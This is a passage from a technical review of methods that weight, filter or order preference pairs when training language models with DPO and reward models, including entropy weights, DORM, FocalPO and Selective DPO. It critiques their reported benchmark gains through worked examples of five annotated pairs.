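EAST improved eleven of the twelve results, by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and left one unchanged. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because Wang, Deng and colleagues tried 16 values of the exponent a and, at least for fine-tuning the smaller model, reported the one that scored best on the benchmark. On GSM8K, that model scored 51.8% with the best positive exponent, compared with 50.1% without weights. But it also improved, to 50.8%, with a = −1, which gives more weight to problems the model is confident about. Favouring uncertain problems may therefore account for only part of the gain.

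Wang, Deng and colleagues also tried two weights that estimated uncertainty only from the token probabilities of the training solutions. With DPO on MATH, the smaller model scored 28.1% and 28.4% with these weights, which was lower than without weights and lower than with weights based on variation across whole solutions.

EAST's tasks have checkable answers, so the preferred solution in each DPO pair reaches the right result, and high entropy can only mean that the model is unsure. A contested preference pair has no verified answer, so high entropy might reflect disagreement among people.

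### DORM: uncertainty minus disagreement with the label

If labels can be wrong, a developer might want to favour uncertain pairs but also penalise suspicious labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, do this for reward models that predict ratings. They run the model several times with dropout and compute two quantities for each example. The uncertainty u is the variance of the predicted ratings. The disagreement q is the distance between the recorded rating and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The starting weight is

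w₀ = exp(u − γq),

where the positive constant γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because the range is in the denominator of q, the same error lowers the weight more when the model is confident. For example, say the recorded rating is 2, the average prediction is 3, and γ = 1. If the predictions vary widely, with a range of 2 and a variance of 0.42, then q = 0.5 and the weight is 0.92. If they hardly vary, with a range of 0.5 and a variance of 0.03, then q = 2 and the weight is 0.14. A label that the model confidently contradicts, like pair 3's, would therefore lose most of its influence, even though all five annotators agreed with it.

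To test whether the formula separates hard examples from mislabelled ones, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs with similar human scores (the "hard" group) to 1,000 examples whose scores they had altered with random noise (the "noisy" group). The hard group had an average u of 0.23 and an average q of 0.34, while the noisy group had 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, these averages give weights of 0.90 and 0.62. About three quarters of the gap in the exponent comes from q, so the formula separates the groups more by penalising disagreement than by rewarding uncertainty. Altering a score also raises q almost automatically but leaves u unchanged, since u does not depend on the label. Many of the "hard" pairs may be near ties, since their scores are similar.

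In a second stage, DORM trains the reward model on the weighted data while adjusting the weights to reduce the model's error on a separate, high-quality validation set. A penalty proportional to (w − w₀)² keeps each weight w close to its starting value w₀. Training a new model for every change in the weights would be too slow, so DORM updates a second copy of the model alongside the first and uses the difference between them to estimate the effect of each change.

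The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for a reward model with 12 billion parameters trained on 50,000 examples. The two versions without tuning also trained on the 3,500 validation examples.

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.3 |
| Starting weights only | 86.4 |
| Tuned, without starting weights | 89.1 |
| Both stages | 90.2 |

The starting weights add 1.1 points with or without tuning, while tuning adds 3.8. Most of DORM's benefit therefore comes from the validation set rather than the model's uncertainty. The score also depends on how uncertainty is measured. Replacing dropout with an ensemble gave 86.1, and a sigmoid-based estimate that needs less compute gave 85.2, no better than using no weights.

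To save computation, the researchers assigned weights to whole datasets instead of single examples. During training, the average weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce judges' biases, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A dataset-level weight can reduce the influence of a poor source, but it applies equally to hard pairs and mislabelled pairs from the same source.

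DORM's reward model also produced better training labels for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After DPO on these labels, the Mistral model's answers won 61.2% of comparisons against those of a model trained on the unweighted reward model's labels, according to a third reward model.

### A weight that peaks at an even split

Bai, Zeng and Zhu (2026), in *Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary*, published in October, use a simpler weight:

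w = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

Bai and colleagues define p as the model's pass rate on a question, not as a label probability. The model answers each question about a medical image 16 times, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that reach the verified answer. The weight is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. They keep only the questions with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, about 62% of the total. For each one, they pair the correct and incorrect attempts that share the longest opening, so that DPO training focuses on the point where the reasoning goes wrong.

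DPO on these pairs raised average accuracy on six medical benchmarks from 51.5% to 57.9%. Setting all the weights to 1 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while pairing attempts at random lowered it by 1.2 and removing the filter lowered it by 1.6. The weights may have little effect because their range is narrow. With 16 attempts, the filter keeps pass rates from 4/16 to 12/16, so the weights only range from 0.5 to 1.

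For the five example pairs, p in the formula is again the label probability, so the weight equals 1 − C, where C is the confidence weight from CW-PO. The last two columns give the total push on each pair under plain DPO and with the new weight.

| Pair | Votes | p | C | w | DPO push, 1 − p | Weighted push, w(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
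| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

Pair 2's high weight is appropriate, since all five annotators agree and the model has not yet learned why. But pair 5 gets the same weight and push, although two of its five annotators preferred the other answer, and its share of the total push rises from 24% to 41%. The weighting also reduces pair 3's share from 47% to 18%. This would be useful if pair 3's label were wrong, but the label is right, so the reduction slows the correction of a real error.

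### Results on preference data

Qi, Xu and Jin tested a related rule on ordinary preference data in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025). They used a preference-aligned model to compute the DPO margin of every pair in four datasets, one with human labels and three with synthetic labels, and kept the 10% with the lowest margins. They then trained a different model with DPO on the selected pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10% of the pairs. Training on the selected pairs also beat training on all the pairs for three of the four datasets and nearly tied on the fourth.

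Qi and colleagues justify their choice by the high entropy of pairs with margins near zero, and their theory sets aside negative margins as inverted preferences. But their procedure selects pairs in order from the lowest margin, so it takes the most negative ones first. Among the five example pairs, it would select pair 3 before pairs 2 and 5. If the first model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, it will disagree with the label on every selected pair. The results are therefore better evidence for training on pairs a model appears to get wrong than on pairs it is unsure about. They also suggest that many of the labels the model disagreed with were correct, or at least useful.

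*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a weighting method closer to the boundary weight. It strengthens the training signal from pairs with small reward-model margins and weakens the signal from pairs with large ones.

By contrast, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that DPO on Llama-3-8B worked steadily less well as the training pairs got more difficult. The two findings may be compatible. The difficult pairs in that paper are those whose two responses got similar judge scores, so they may be near ties. Qi and colleagues select pairs that a model struggles to rank, which can include more useful pairs with a clear winner, like pair 2.

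### Which direction suits which labels

Chang and colleagues observed that favouring easy examples tends to work when labels are noisy, and favouring hard ones when labels are clean. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a label names the better answer with probability r, and that the model gives that answer a probability m. DPO pushes towards the better answer with strength 1 − m if the label is right, and away from it with strength m if the label is wrong. The average push is

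r(1 − m) − (1 − r)m = r − m.

With verified labels, r = 1, so the average push is 0.5 on a pair where m is 0.5 and 0.05 on one where m is already 0.95. In that case, it makes sense to give the uncertain pair more weight. But if its label is right only 55% of the time, its average push is also 0.05, and most of what the model learns from any single label is noise.

Whether to give uncertain pairs more weight depends on how reliable their labels are, and their error rate can differ from that of the whole dataset. If 20% of labels are wrong at every level of model confidence, pairs the model is undecided about still get an average push of 0.3 in the right direction. The case for favouring confident pairs is strongest when label errors are concentrated where the model is unsure.

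If the helper in CW-PO is well calibrated, the labels it is unsure about are the ones it most often gets wrong. But in EAST and the medical method, the correct answer comes from outside the model, so the model's uncertainty is no reason to distrust the label.

Human preference labels fall between these cases. They don't come from the model, but people may also have struggled to judge some of the pairs the model is unsure about. A developer could measure how often this happens by asking several new annotators to judge a few hundred pairs with p near 0.5. If the annotators mostly confirm the recorded labels, as they would on pair 2, the developer has good reason to give uncertain pairs more weight. If they are often divided, as on pair 5, the extra weight would mostly train the model to favor one response where people disagree.

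## Focal loss applied to preference pairs

Weighting by uncertainty favours examples the model is uncertain about, whereas focal loss, a method from computer vision, favours examples the model gets wrong. Focal loss works well when the labels are reliable, but when they aren't, an apparent mistake by the model may be an error in the label. FocalPO, a variant of DPO, therefore does the reverse and gives less weight than DPO does to pairs whose labels the model assigns a low probability p.

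### The original focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, trained a program to find objects in photographs. Detectors of this kind check up to 100,000 locations per image, and only a few contain an object. The rest are background, which is mostly easy to recognise. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Each easy location adds little to the total loss, but together they can outweigh the objects the detector misses. The focal loss shrinks their contribution:

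−(1 − p)^γ log p.

At γ = 0, the focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, it is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy for an example with p = 0.9, but at most four times smaller for one with p below 0.5. Suppose an image has 1,000 background locations with p = 0.9 and one object with p = 0.1. The background contributes 105 to the cross-entropy loss and the object 2.3, while their contributions to the focal loss are 1.1 and 1.9.

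Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) applies focal loss to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and warns that the loss could be counterproductive on noisy data.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, use a condition that makes a loss robust to random errors. For two possible labels, the condition is that L(p) + L(1 − p) equals the same constant C for every p. Suppose random errors reverse a share η of the labels, and the model gives the correct label a probability of p. The average loss is then

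(1 − η)L(p) + ηL(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)L(p) + ηC.

If η is below one half, the errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best p is the same as with clean labels. The loss 1 − p meets this condition, but cross-entropy and the focal loss do not. But when Ma and colleagues trained image classifiers with 60% of the labels wrong, the robust losses they tested fitted the data poorly, and some failed to converge.

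### Focal loss in reward models

Several developers have used the original focal loss to train reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on a 27-billion-parameter model. The model scored 93.6 on RewardBench when trained with the focal loss and 93.8 with the plain loss. With the focal loss, it did slightly better on difficult chat comparisons (91.8 against 91.4) and worse on ordinary ones (94.3 against 95.8).

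The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a version that reduces the weight only of pairs with p above 0.5 and leaves all others at 1. This is meant to prevent overfitting on a large number of easy pairs. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies the usual focal factor by a second weight based on how strongly the preferred answer won, so a narrow win counts for less even if the pair is hard for the model.

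### Why DPO leaves many rankings uncorrected

Liu, Yu and colleagues developed FocalPO partly because Chen and colleagues had found in 2024 that DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs a model initially ranked wrongly. DPO's loss still fell, mostly because the margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues also explain why these rankings are hard to correct. Let c be the log of the ratio π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x), which is positive if the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The DPO margin is then

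M = β { log[π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] + c }.

The trained model ranks the pair correctly once the log in this formula reaches zero, which happens when M reaches βc and p reaches σ(βc). With β = 0.1, p must reach 0.73 for a pair with c = 10 and 0.993 for one with c = 50. For the second pair, DPO's factor 1 − p has dropped to 0.007 by that point, so the push towards the preferred answer almost disappears before the ranking changes.

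Liu and colleagues take this finding as a reason to put less emphasis on misranked pairs, but it supports FocalPO only indirectly because the two papers define misranking differently. Chen and colleagues rank answers by the model's own probabilities, while FocalPO uses p. Since every p starts at 0.5, DPO at first gives no extra emphasis to the pairs that Chen and colleagues call misranked. Later in training, a pair with c = 50 and p = 0.9 would still be misranked by their definition, but FocalPO would treat it as correctly ranked and leave its weight almost unchanged.

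Correcting more rankings may not produce a better model either. In the same study, the model's win rate rose with the share of correct rankings early in training, but later fell while that share kept rising.

### The FocalPO gradient

Liu and colleagues first changed the sign of the exponent in the focal loss, which gives a factor of (1 − p)^(−γ). Because this often caused numerical errors in training, they replaced it with p^γ. They call this an approximation, but the two factors share little beyond their direction. The first mainly raises the weight of pairs with a high p, while the second lowers the weight of pairs with a low p. The loss they use is

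−p^γ log p.

To find how strongly each pair pushes the model, differentiate the loss with respect to p, then multiply by the derivative of p with respect to the margin:

d(−p^γ ln p)/dp = −p^(γ−1)(1 + γ ln p), and dp/dM = p(1 − p).

The product, with its sign reversed, is the push towards the preferred answer:

(1 − p) · p^γ · (1 + γ ln p).

The first factor is the one from DPO, and the second is the new weight. The third appears because the gradient also passes through the weight, which depends on p. The table shows the push on the five example pairs, including under FocalPO's formula with γ = 0.5, ten times the paper's 0.05.

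| Pair | Votes | p | DPO | Original focal loss, γ = 2 | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | FocalPO formula, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The original focal loss raises pair 3's share of the total push from 47% to 71%. The increase helps the model because all five annotators agree with this pair's label, but a mislabelled pair with the same p would get the same push. FocalPO lowers pair 3's share to 43%, but the pair still has more influence than any other.

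In Liu and colleagues' formula with γ = 0.05, the push peaks at 0.71 when p is about 0.096 (a margin of −2.2) and is only 0.47 at a margin of zero. This doesn't match their description of the push as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for pairs with a margin near zero. A misranked pair gets a smaller push than an evenly balanced one only if its p is below about 0.001. FocalPO reduces the weight of misranked pairs relative to DPO, but moderately misranked pairs still have the most influence.

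The peak moves to a margin of zero when γ is about 0.42. Pair 3's push would then be only 0.015, so the model would learn almost nothing from a correct label it confidently contradicts. The robust loss 1 − p also fits the paper's description, since its push, p(1 − p), is symmetric around a peak at a margin of zero.

### The same formula on mislabelled images

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) test the same formula on image classification in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, where they call it Blurry Loss. They designed it for datasets with labelling mistakes and note that when p falls below e^(−1/γ), the push changes sign and the model learns to reject the recorded label. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.135, which is why pair 3 in the table has a negative value. With FocalPO's γ of 0.05 the threshold is about two in a billion, so reversals should be extremely rare.

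The researchers assigned wrong labels to 10% to 40% of the images at random, trained a classifier on them, and used its predictions to find the errors. They measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most of the errors and flags few correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the scores with 40% wrong labels were 0.77 for cross-entropy, 0.80 for the focal loss and 0.91 for Blurry Loss. The best γ rose from 0.5 with 10% wrong labels to 0.8 with 40%.

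This comparison somewhat favours Blurry Loss, because Pellegrino and colleagues report results at its best γ for each case but used standard settings for the other losses. They also tried γ = 0.05 with a different method of finding errors, on a 100-category version of the dataset. The gains over cross-entropy were much smaller, from 0.745 to 0.759 with 10% wrong labels and from 0.920 to 0.926 with 40%. A γ this small may therefore offer little protection against mislabelled data.

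With noisy labels, the focal loss was better than cross-entropy for finding errors in CIFAR-10 at every error rate, but worse for finding them in handwritten digits.

Reducing the influence of low-p examples also makes it harder to correct a model that starts out wrong. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) trained an image classifier that initially gave one category a probability close to 1 for almost every image. Cross-entropy corrected this bias quickly, and Blurry Loss with γ = 0.7 did so more slowly. A third loss, which ignored every example with p below 0.1, never corrected it. DPO avoids this problem because p starts at 0.5 on every pair, but errors that develop during training could be hard to correct for the same reason.

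### Results on chat benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion parameters) and Mistral-Base (7 billion). They compared FocalPO with DPO and several other methods, including SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. They used a version of GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of a GPT-4 model on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and 500 harder ones from Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent.

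| Model | Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-Base 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
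| Mistral-Base 7B | Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beats DPO in all six rows and SimPO in five. Its largest gain over DPO is 6.5 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval with the length adjustment. Without the adjustment, the gain is 2.3 points, so part of the improvement may come from shorter answers. The other differences are small for benchmarks of this size. A win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than FocalPO's one-point lead over SimPO.

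For Mistral, it is also unclear whether the weights varied enough to matter. This model was trained with β = 0.01, so a pair reaches a margin of −2.2 only if the log-probability of the rejected answer rises by about 220 more than that of the preferred one. If the two changes differ by less than 50, FocalPO multiplies the DPO gradient by between 0.91 and 0.95, which is almost the same as lowering the learning rate slightly for every pair.

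Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, using the original focal factor (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1 to emphasise misranked pairs. The resulting model did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better. They conclude that emphasising pairs the model already ranks correctly works better. But the focal factor is a much stronger change, reducing the push on pair 1 by about 90%, while FocalPO changes none of the five pushes by more than 21%. The test therefore shows that strongly emphasising misranked pairs can do harm, but mild emphasis might not.

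This result does not necessarily contradict that of Qi and colleagues, who got better models by training on the pairs with the lowest margins. They took their margins from a separate model that had already completed preference training, and FocalPO still updates the model most on moderately misranked pairs.

FocalPO's training sets can't show how it handles human disagreement, because neither includes human votes. GPT-4 labelled the pairs for Mistral, and a reward model called ArmoRM labelled those for Llama, so a low p means that the model being trained ranks the two answers differently from the labelling model. GPT-4 also judged the final answers, so FocalPO's higher scores could partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

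### How focal weights differ from entropy weights

Unlike an entropy weight, a focal weight depends on which answer is labeled as preferred. If someone reverses the label on pair 1 by mistake, p changes from 0.95 to 0.05, but an entropy weight stays the same. The original focal factor with γ = 2 rises from 0.0025 to 0.90, which increases the damage from the mistake. FocalPO's factor p^γ with γ = 0.05 falls from 0.997 to 0.86, which reduces the damage a little.

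But FocalPO also down-weights pair 3, whose label is correct, exactly as much as a mislabelled pair with the same p. Like entropy weights, focal weights can't separate pair 1 from pair 4 or pair 2 from pair 5.

*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) compares two signals for identifying label errors in image classification: the loss, which depends on the label, and the model's uncertainty, which doesn't. Either signal was enough when the errors were spread evenly across the wrong categories, but both were necessary when the errors favoured particular categories.

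Preference labels can have a similar bias, for example if hurried annotators often choose the longer answer by mistake. A model trained on enough of these labels will learn to prefer longer answers. Its p on the mislabelled pairs will then be high, and FocalPO will give them nearly full weight.

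## Difficulty filters and easy-to-hard curricula

FocalPO keeps every pair and slightly reduces the influence of those the model ranks wrongly. A difficulty filter removes such pairs from the training set, and a curriculum presents the easy pairs first. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) combine a filter with a curriculum and call the method Selective DPO. They argue that a correctly labeled pair can still be too hard for a particular model, and that training on such pairs makes the model worse.

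### Held-out loss as a measure of difficulty

A model's loss on a pair it has trained on is an unreliable measure of difficulty, because the model may have memorised the label. Gao and colleagues therefore split the dataset at random into two halves, train one model with DPO on each half, and use each model to score the half it has not seen. They repeat this with three different splits, which gives six models and three held-out losses for every pair. A pair's difficulty is the average of its three losses, each equal to −log p. They keep the easiest pairs (half the dataset, for UltraFeedback) and train a fresh copy of the starting model on them with ordinary DPO, from easiest to hardest.

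The method ranks pairs instead of comparing p with a fixed threshold, which largely avoids the problem that p depends on β. However, the average loss can rise a lot when just one model assigns the label a very low probability. If two of the models give a label a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.01, the average loss is 1.6, about the same as if all three had given it 0.2.

To check whether difficulty is stable, the researchers also recorded the training step from which a model's p on a held-out pair stays above about 0.6. They tested 300 pairs on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using ten training subsets for each model. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs. For each model, the rank correlation between a pair's average step and its average held-out loss was 0.92 or 0.93, so the loss is a good substitute for the step and takes much less compute.

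A learning order that stays the same across runs doesn't show why a pair is hard. A mislabeled pair contradicts the other labels in every run, so every model should learn it late or never.

Suppose all three held-out models give the five example pairs the usual values of p:

| Pair | Votes | p | Held-out loss | Keeping the easiest 40% | Keeping the easiest 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Stays | Stays |
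| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Goes | Stays |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Goes | Stays |
| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | Goes | Goes |

The filter removes pair 3 first, although all five annotators agree with its label. It keeps pair 4, which is contested, and the curriculum ranks pair 4 equal first with pair 1.

The filter affects contested pairs differently if each label is one person's vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer answer on many similar pairs, and the held-out models are calibrated. Labels favouring the longer answer then have p = 0.6 and a loss of 0.51, while those favouring the shorter one have p = 0.4 and a loss of 0.92. The filter removes the minority's votes first, so the remaining data overstate how much people agree.

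### Gains and costs

Replacing DPO with Selective DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 9–16%, meaning percentage points. The length-adjusted gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 6.6 and 8.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing win rates, as judged by a reward model, on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, so the AlpacaEval gains may be slightly overstated.

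The filter can also make a model lose skills. The pairs near the point where performance began to decline include a long addition and a translation from Japanese to Filipino, both correctly labelled. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Part of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't accept. But the other three models also scored below their DPO versions, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

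### Noise, order or capacity

When the researchers trained on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. They tested several explanations for this decline using Mistral-7B and Argilla, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs with fewer labelling mistakes than UltraFeedback.

To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance still declined, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. But this test can detect label noise only if most of those pairs are mislabelled. If 30% are, reversing every label raises their error rate to 70%, even though removing the mislabelled pairs might have helped.

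The test is even less informative about contested pairs, because neither label is an error. Reversing a 3–2 label replaces the view of three annotators with the view of two. Among the five example pairs, the hardest 40% would be pair 3 and either pair 2 or pair 5. Reversing pairs 2 and 3 makes correct labels wrong, and reversing pair 5 replaces the majority's choice with the minority's. The flipping test would therefore fail whether or not the hardest pairs included a contested one. To find out how many hard pairs are contested, researchers would need several human votes on each pair, which these experiments did not include.

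A more selective correction reversed only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM identified as wrong. It raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate by just 0.3 and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback. This is better evidence against mislabelling as the main cause, but it depends on how well ArmoRM recognises mistakes. A later section covers methods of this kind.

The paper's examples do point to some noise. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely to be mislabelled, conceptually complex, or different from the rest of the data. In one hard pair, a user asked the model to add punctuation to a short phrase. The rejected answer did only that, while the preferred one went on to describe the coast of Alaska. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answers were full of giggling and bouncing. But in one of the three hardest, the preferred answer had a similarly excitable style and the rejected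 one was "Yes." Held-out loss therefore partly measures how far a label departs from the pattern in the other labels, which can result from a mistake or a difference in taste.

The order of the training pairs seems to matter much less than which pairs are selected. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, for four models and two datasets. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the decline, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch of the sorted data. The result with random pairs counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy pairs because the material changed abruptly.

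The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from three sizes of Qwen2.5. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of Argilla, the 7-billion one with 71%, and the 14-billion one with 81%. Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one, so the 14-billion model could probably use some pairs that the smallest could not. Since a wrong label wouldn't become useful just because the model is larger, this suggests that some of the hard pairs have correct labels. The hardest 19% could still be mislabelled, contested or too hard for all three models.

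Larger models might also be better at sorting mislabelled pairs to the end, which would explain part of the trend. Each percentage is the peak of a parabola fitted to results from ten runs on one small dataset, so the exact values are uncertain. If the trend continues, a filter for a much larger model should remove fewer pairs, and a greater share of those pairs may be mislabelled.

### Large margins or small ones

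Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour easy pairs even more strongly. They trained on only the 10% of UltraFeedback with the largest combined margins and gained 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 over training on the full dataset. They argue on theoretical grounds that random errors shrink the reward differences a model learns, and that selecting pairs with large margins partly compensates by exaggerating those differences.

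One margin comes from an external reward model and the other from a small model trained with DPO. The two were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with a large positive margin from one source had a strongly negative margin from the other. By contrast, margins from DPO-trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. Whether a pair counts as hard may therefore depend more on the kind of scorer than on its size.

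Deng and colleagues convert each margin into a probability and combine them as if the sources were independent:

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

The formula combines two probabilities of 0.9 into 0.99, and combines 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5. This reduces the influence of mistakes that only one scorer makes. But if both scorers have learned the majority's taste, they will agree on pair 4, and the formula counts their agreement as independent confirmation.

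Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest margins, so they would select pair 3 first, while Selective DPO would drop it first. In their experiments, their method beat Selective DPO by 1.3 to 3.1 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval across four datasets. However, they limited every selection method to 10% of the data, and at that level Selective DPO did no better than random selection on any dataset. Selective DPO normally keeps half or more, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping too little leaves the model with only the simplest examples. It is also unclear how closely Qi and colleagues' version matches the original, because they describe Selective DPO as selecting for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, while the original uses held-out loss.

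The two methods also use different models to measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues train their models on the rest of the same dataset, so a high loss means a label doesn't follow from the other labels. Qi and colleagues use an outside model, so a low margin means that model contradicts the label or only weakly supports it. Neither measure is enough to distinguish a useful correction from a mistake.

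*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes a compromise that measures how much a model still has to learn from each pair. It takes the size of a reward model's margin as the target and subtracts the size of the current margin of the model in training, so pairs with a large target and a small current margin score highest. If the target is 3 for both pair 2 and pair 3, pair 2, with a current margin of 0.2, scores 2.8. Pair 3 has a current margin of −2.2, but the formula ignores the sign, so it scores only 0.8. The score therefore understates how much the model has left to learn from pairs it gets confidently wrong.

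### Imitating the preferred answer of a hard pair

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes keeping the hard pairs but training on them differently. It attributes the harm they do to *likelihood displacement*, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. This can happen because the DPO margin depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 30, the margin is 2 and p is 0.88. The loss has improved, but the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. The risk may be greater when the two answers are similar, since lowering the probability of one then tends to lower that of the other.

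MixDPO first trains with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps between their judge scores, starting with the widest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the hard pairs, those with gaps below 0.5 (about 7,400 pairs in UltraFeedback). In this second stage, the model learns to imitate the preferred answer, and the rejected one is not used. Like Selective DPO, MixDPO excludes the hard pairs from DPO training.

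The table shows win rates in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 16.8 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 20.4 | 20.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
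| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

MixDPO does best on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it does worse than plain DPO for Llama and about the same for Mistral. The table also weakens the case for Selective DPO, because its large AlpacaEval gain for Llama disappears after adjustment for length. This suggests that longer answers account for most of the gain here.

Imitating the preferred answers in hard pairs, rather than dropping those pairs, mainly improved the length-adjusted score, so part of the benefit may come from shorter answers. Imitation also helped only when it was limited to a small share of the data. When the researchers raised the threshold so that the model imitated the preferred answers from about 19,000 pairs, Llama's length-adjusted score fell from 14.4 to 6.5, and with about 31,000 pairs it fell to 3.8.

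In another test, they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that the model trained on the hardest pairs with DPO and on the next hardest by imitation. The adjusted score fell to 8.7, slightly below plain DPO. They meant to test robustness to misjudged difficulty, but the result also supports keeping the hardest tenth out of DPO.

A narrow score gap doesn't necessarily mean a high held-out loss. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs by held-out loss, the score gaps of the easy and hard pairs overlapped too much for the gap to predict difficulty. Pair 3, for example, could be easy by score gap but hard by held-out loss. A judge that agreed with all five annotators would probably give its answers very different scores, so MixDPO would train on it early with DPO, whereas Selective DPO would drop it.

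### Separating hard prompts from close answers

Many curricula for preference training rank pairs only by how close the answers are. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a method for image generators, starts with pairs where the better image is obvious, such as a coherent image and a broken one. It adds subtler pairs in stages and leaves out those too close to judge, to avoid learning the reward model's biases.

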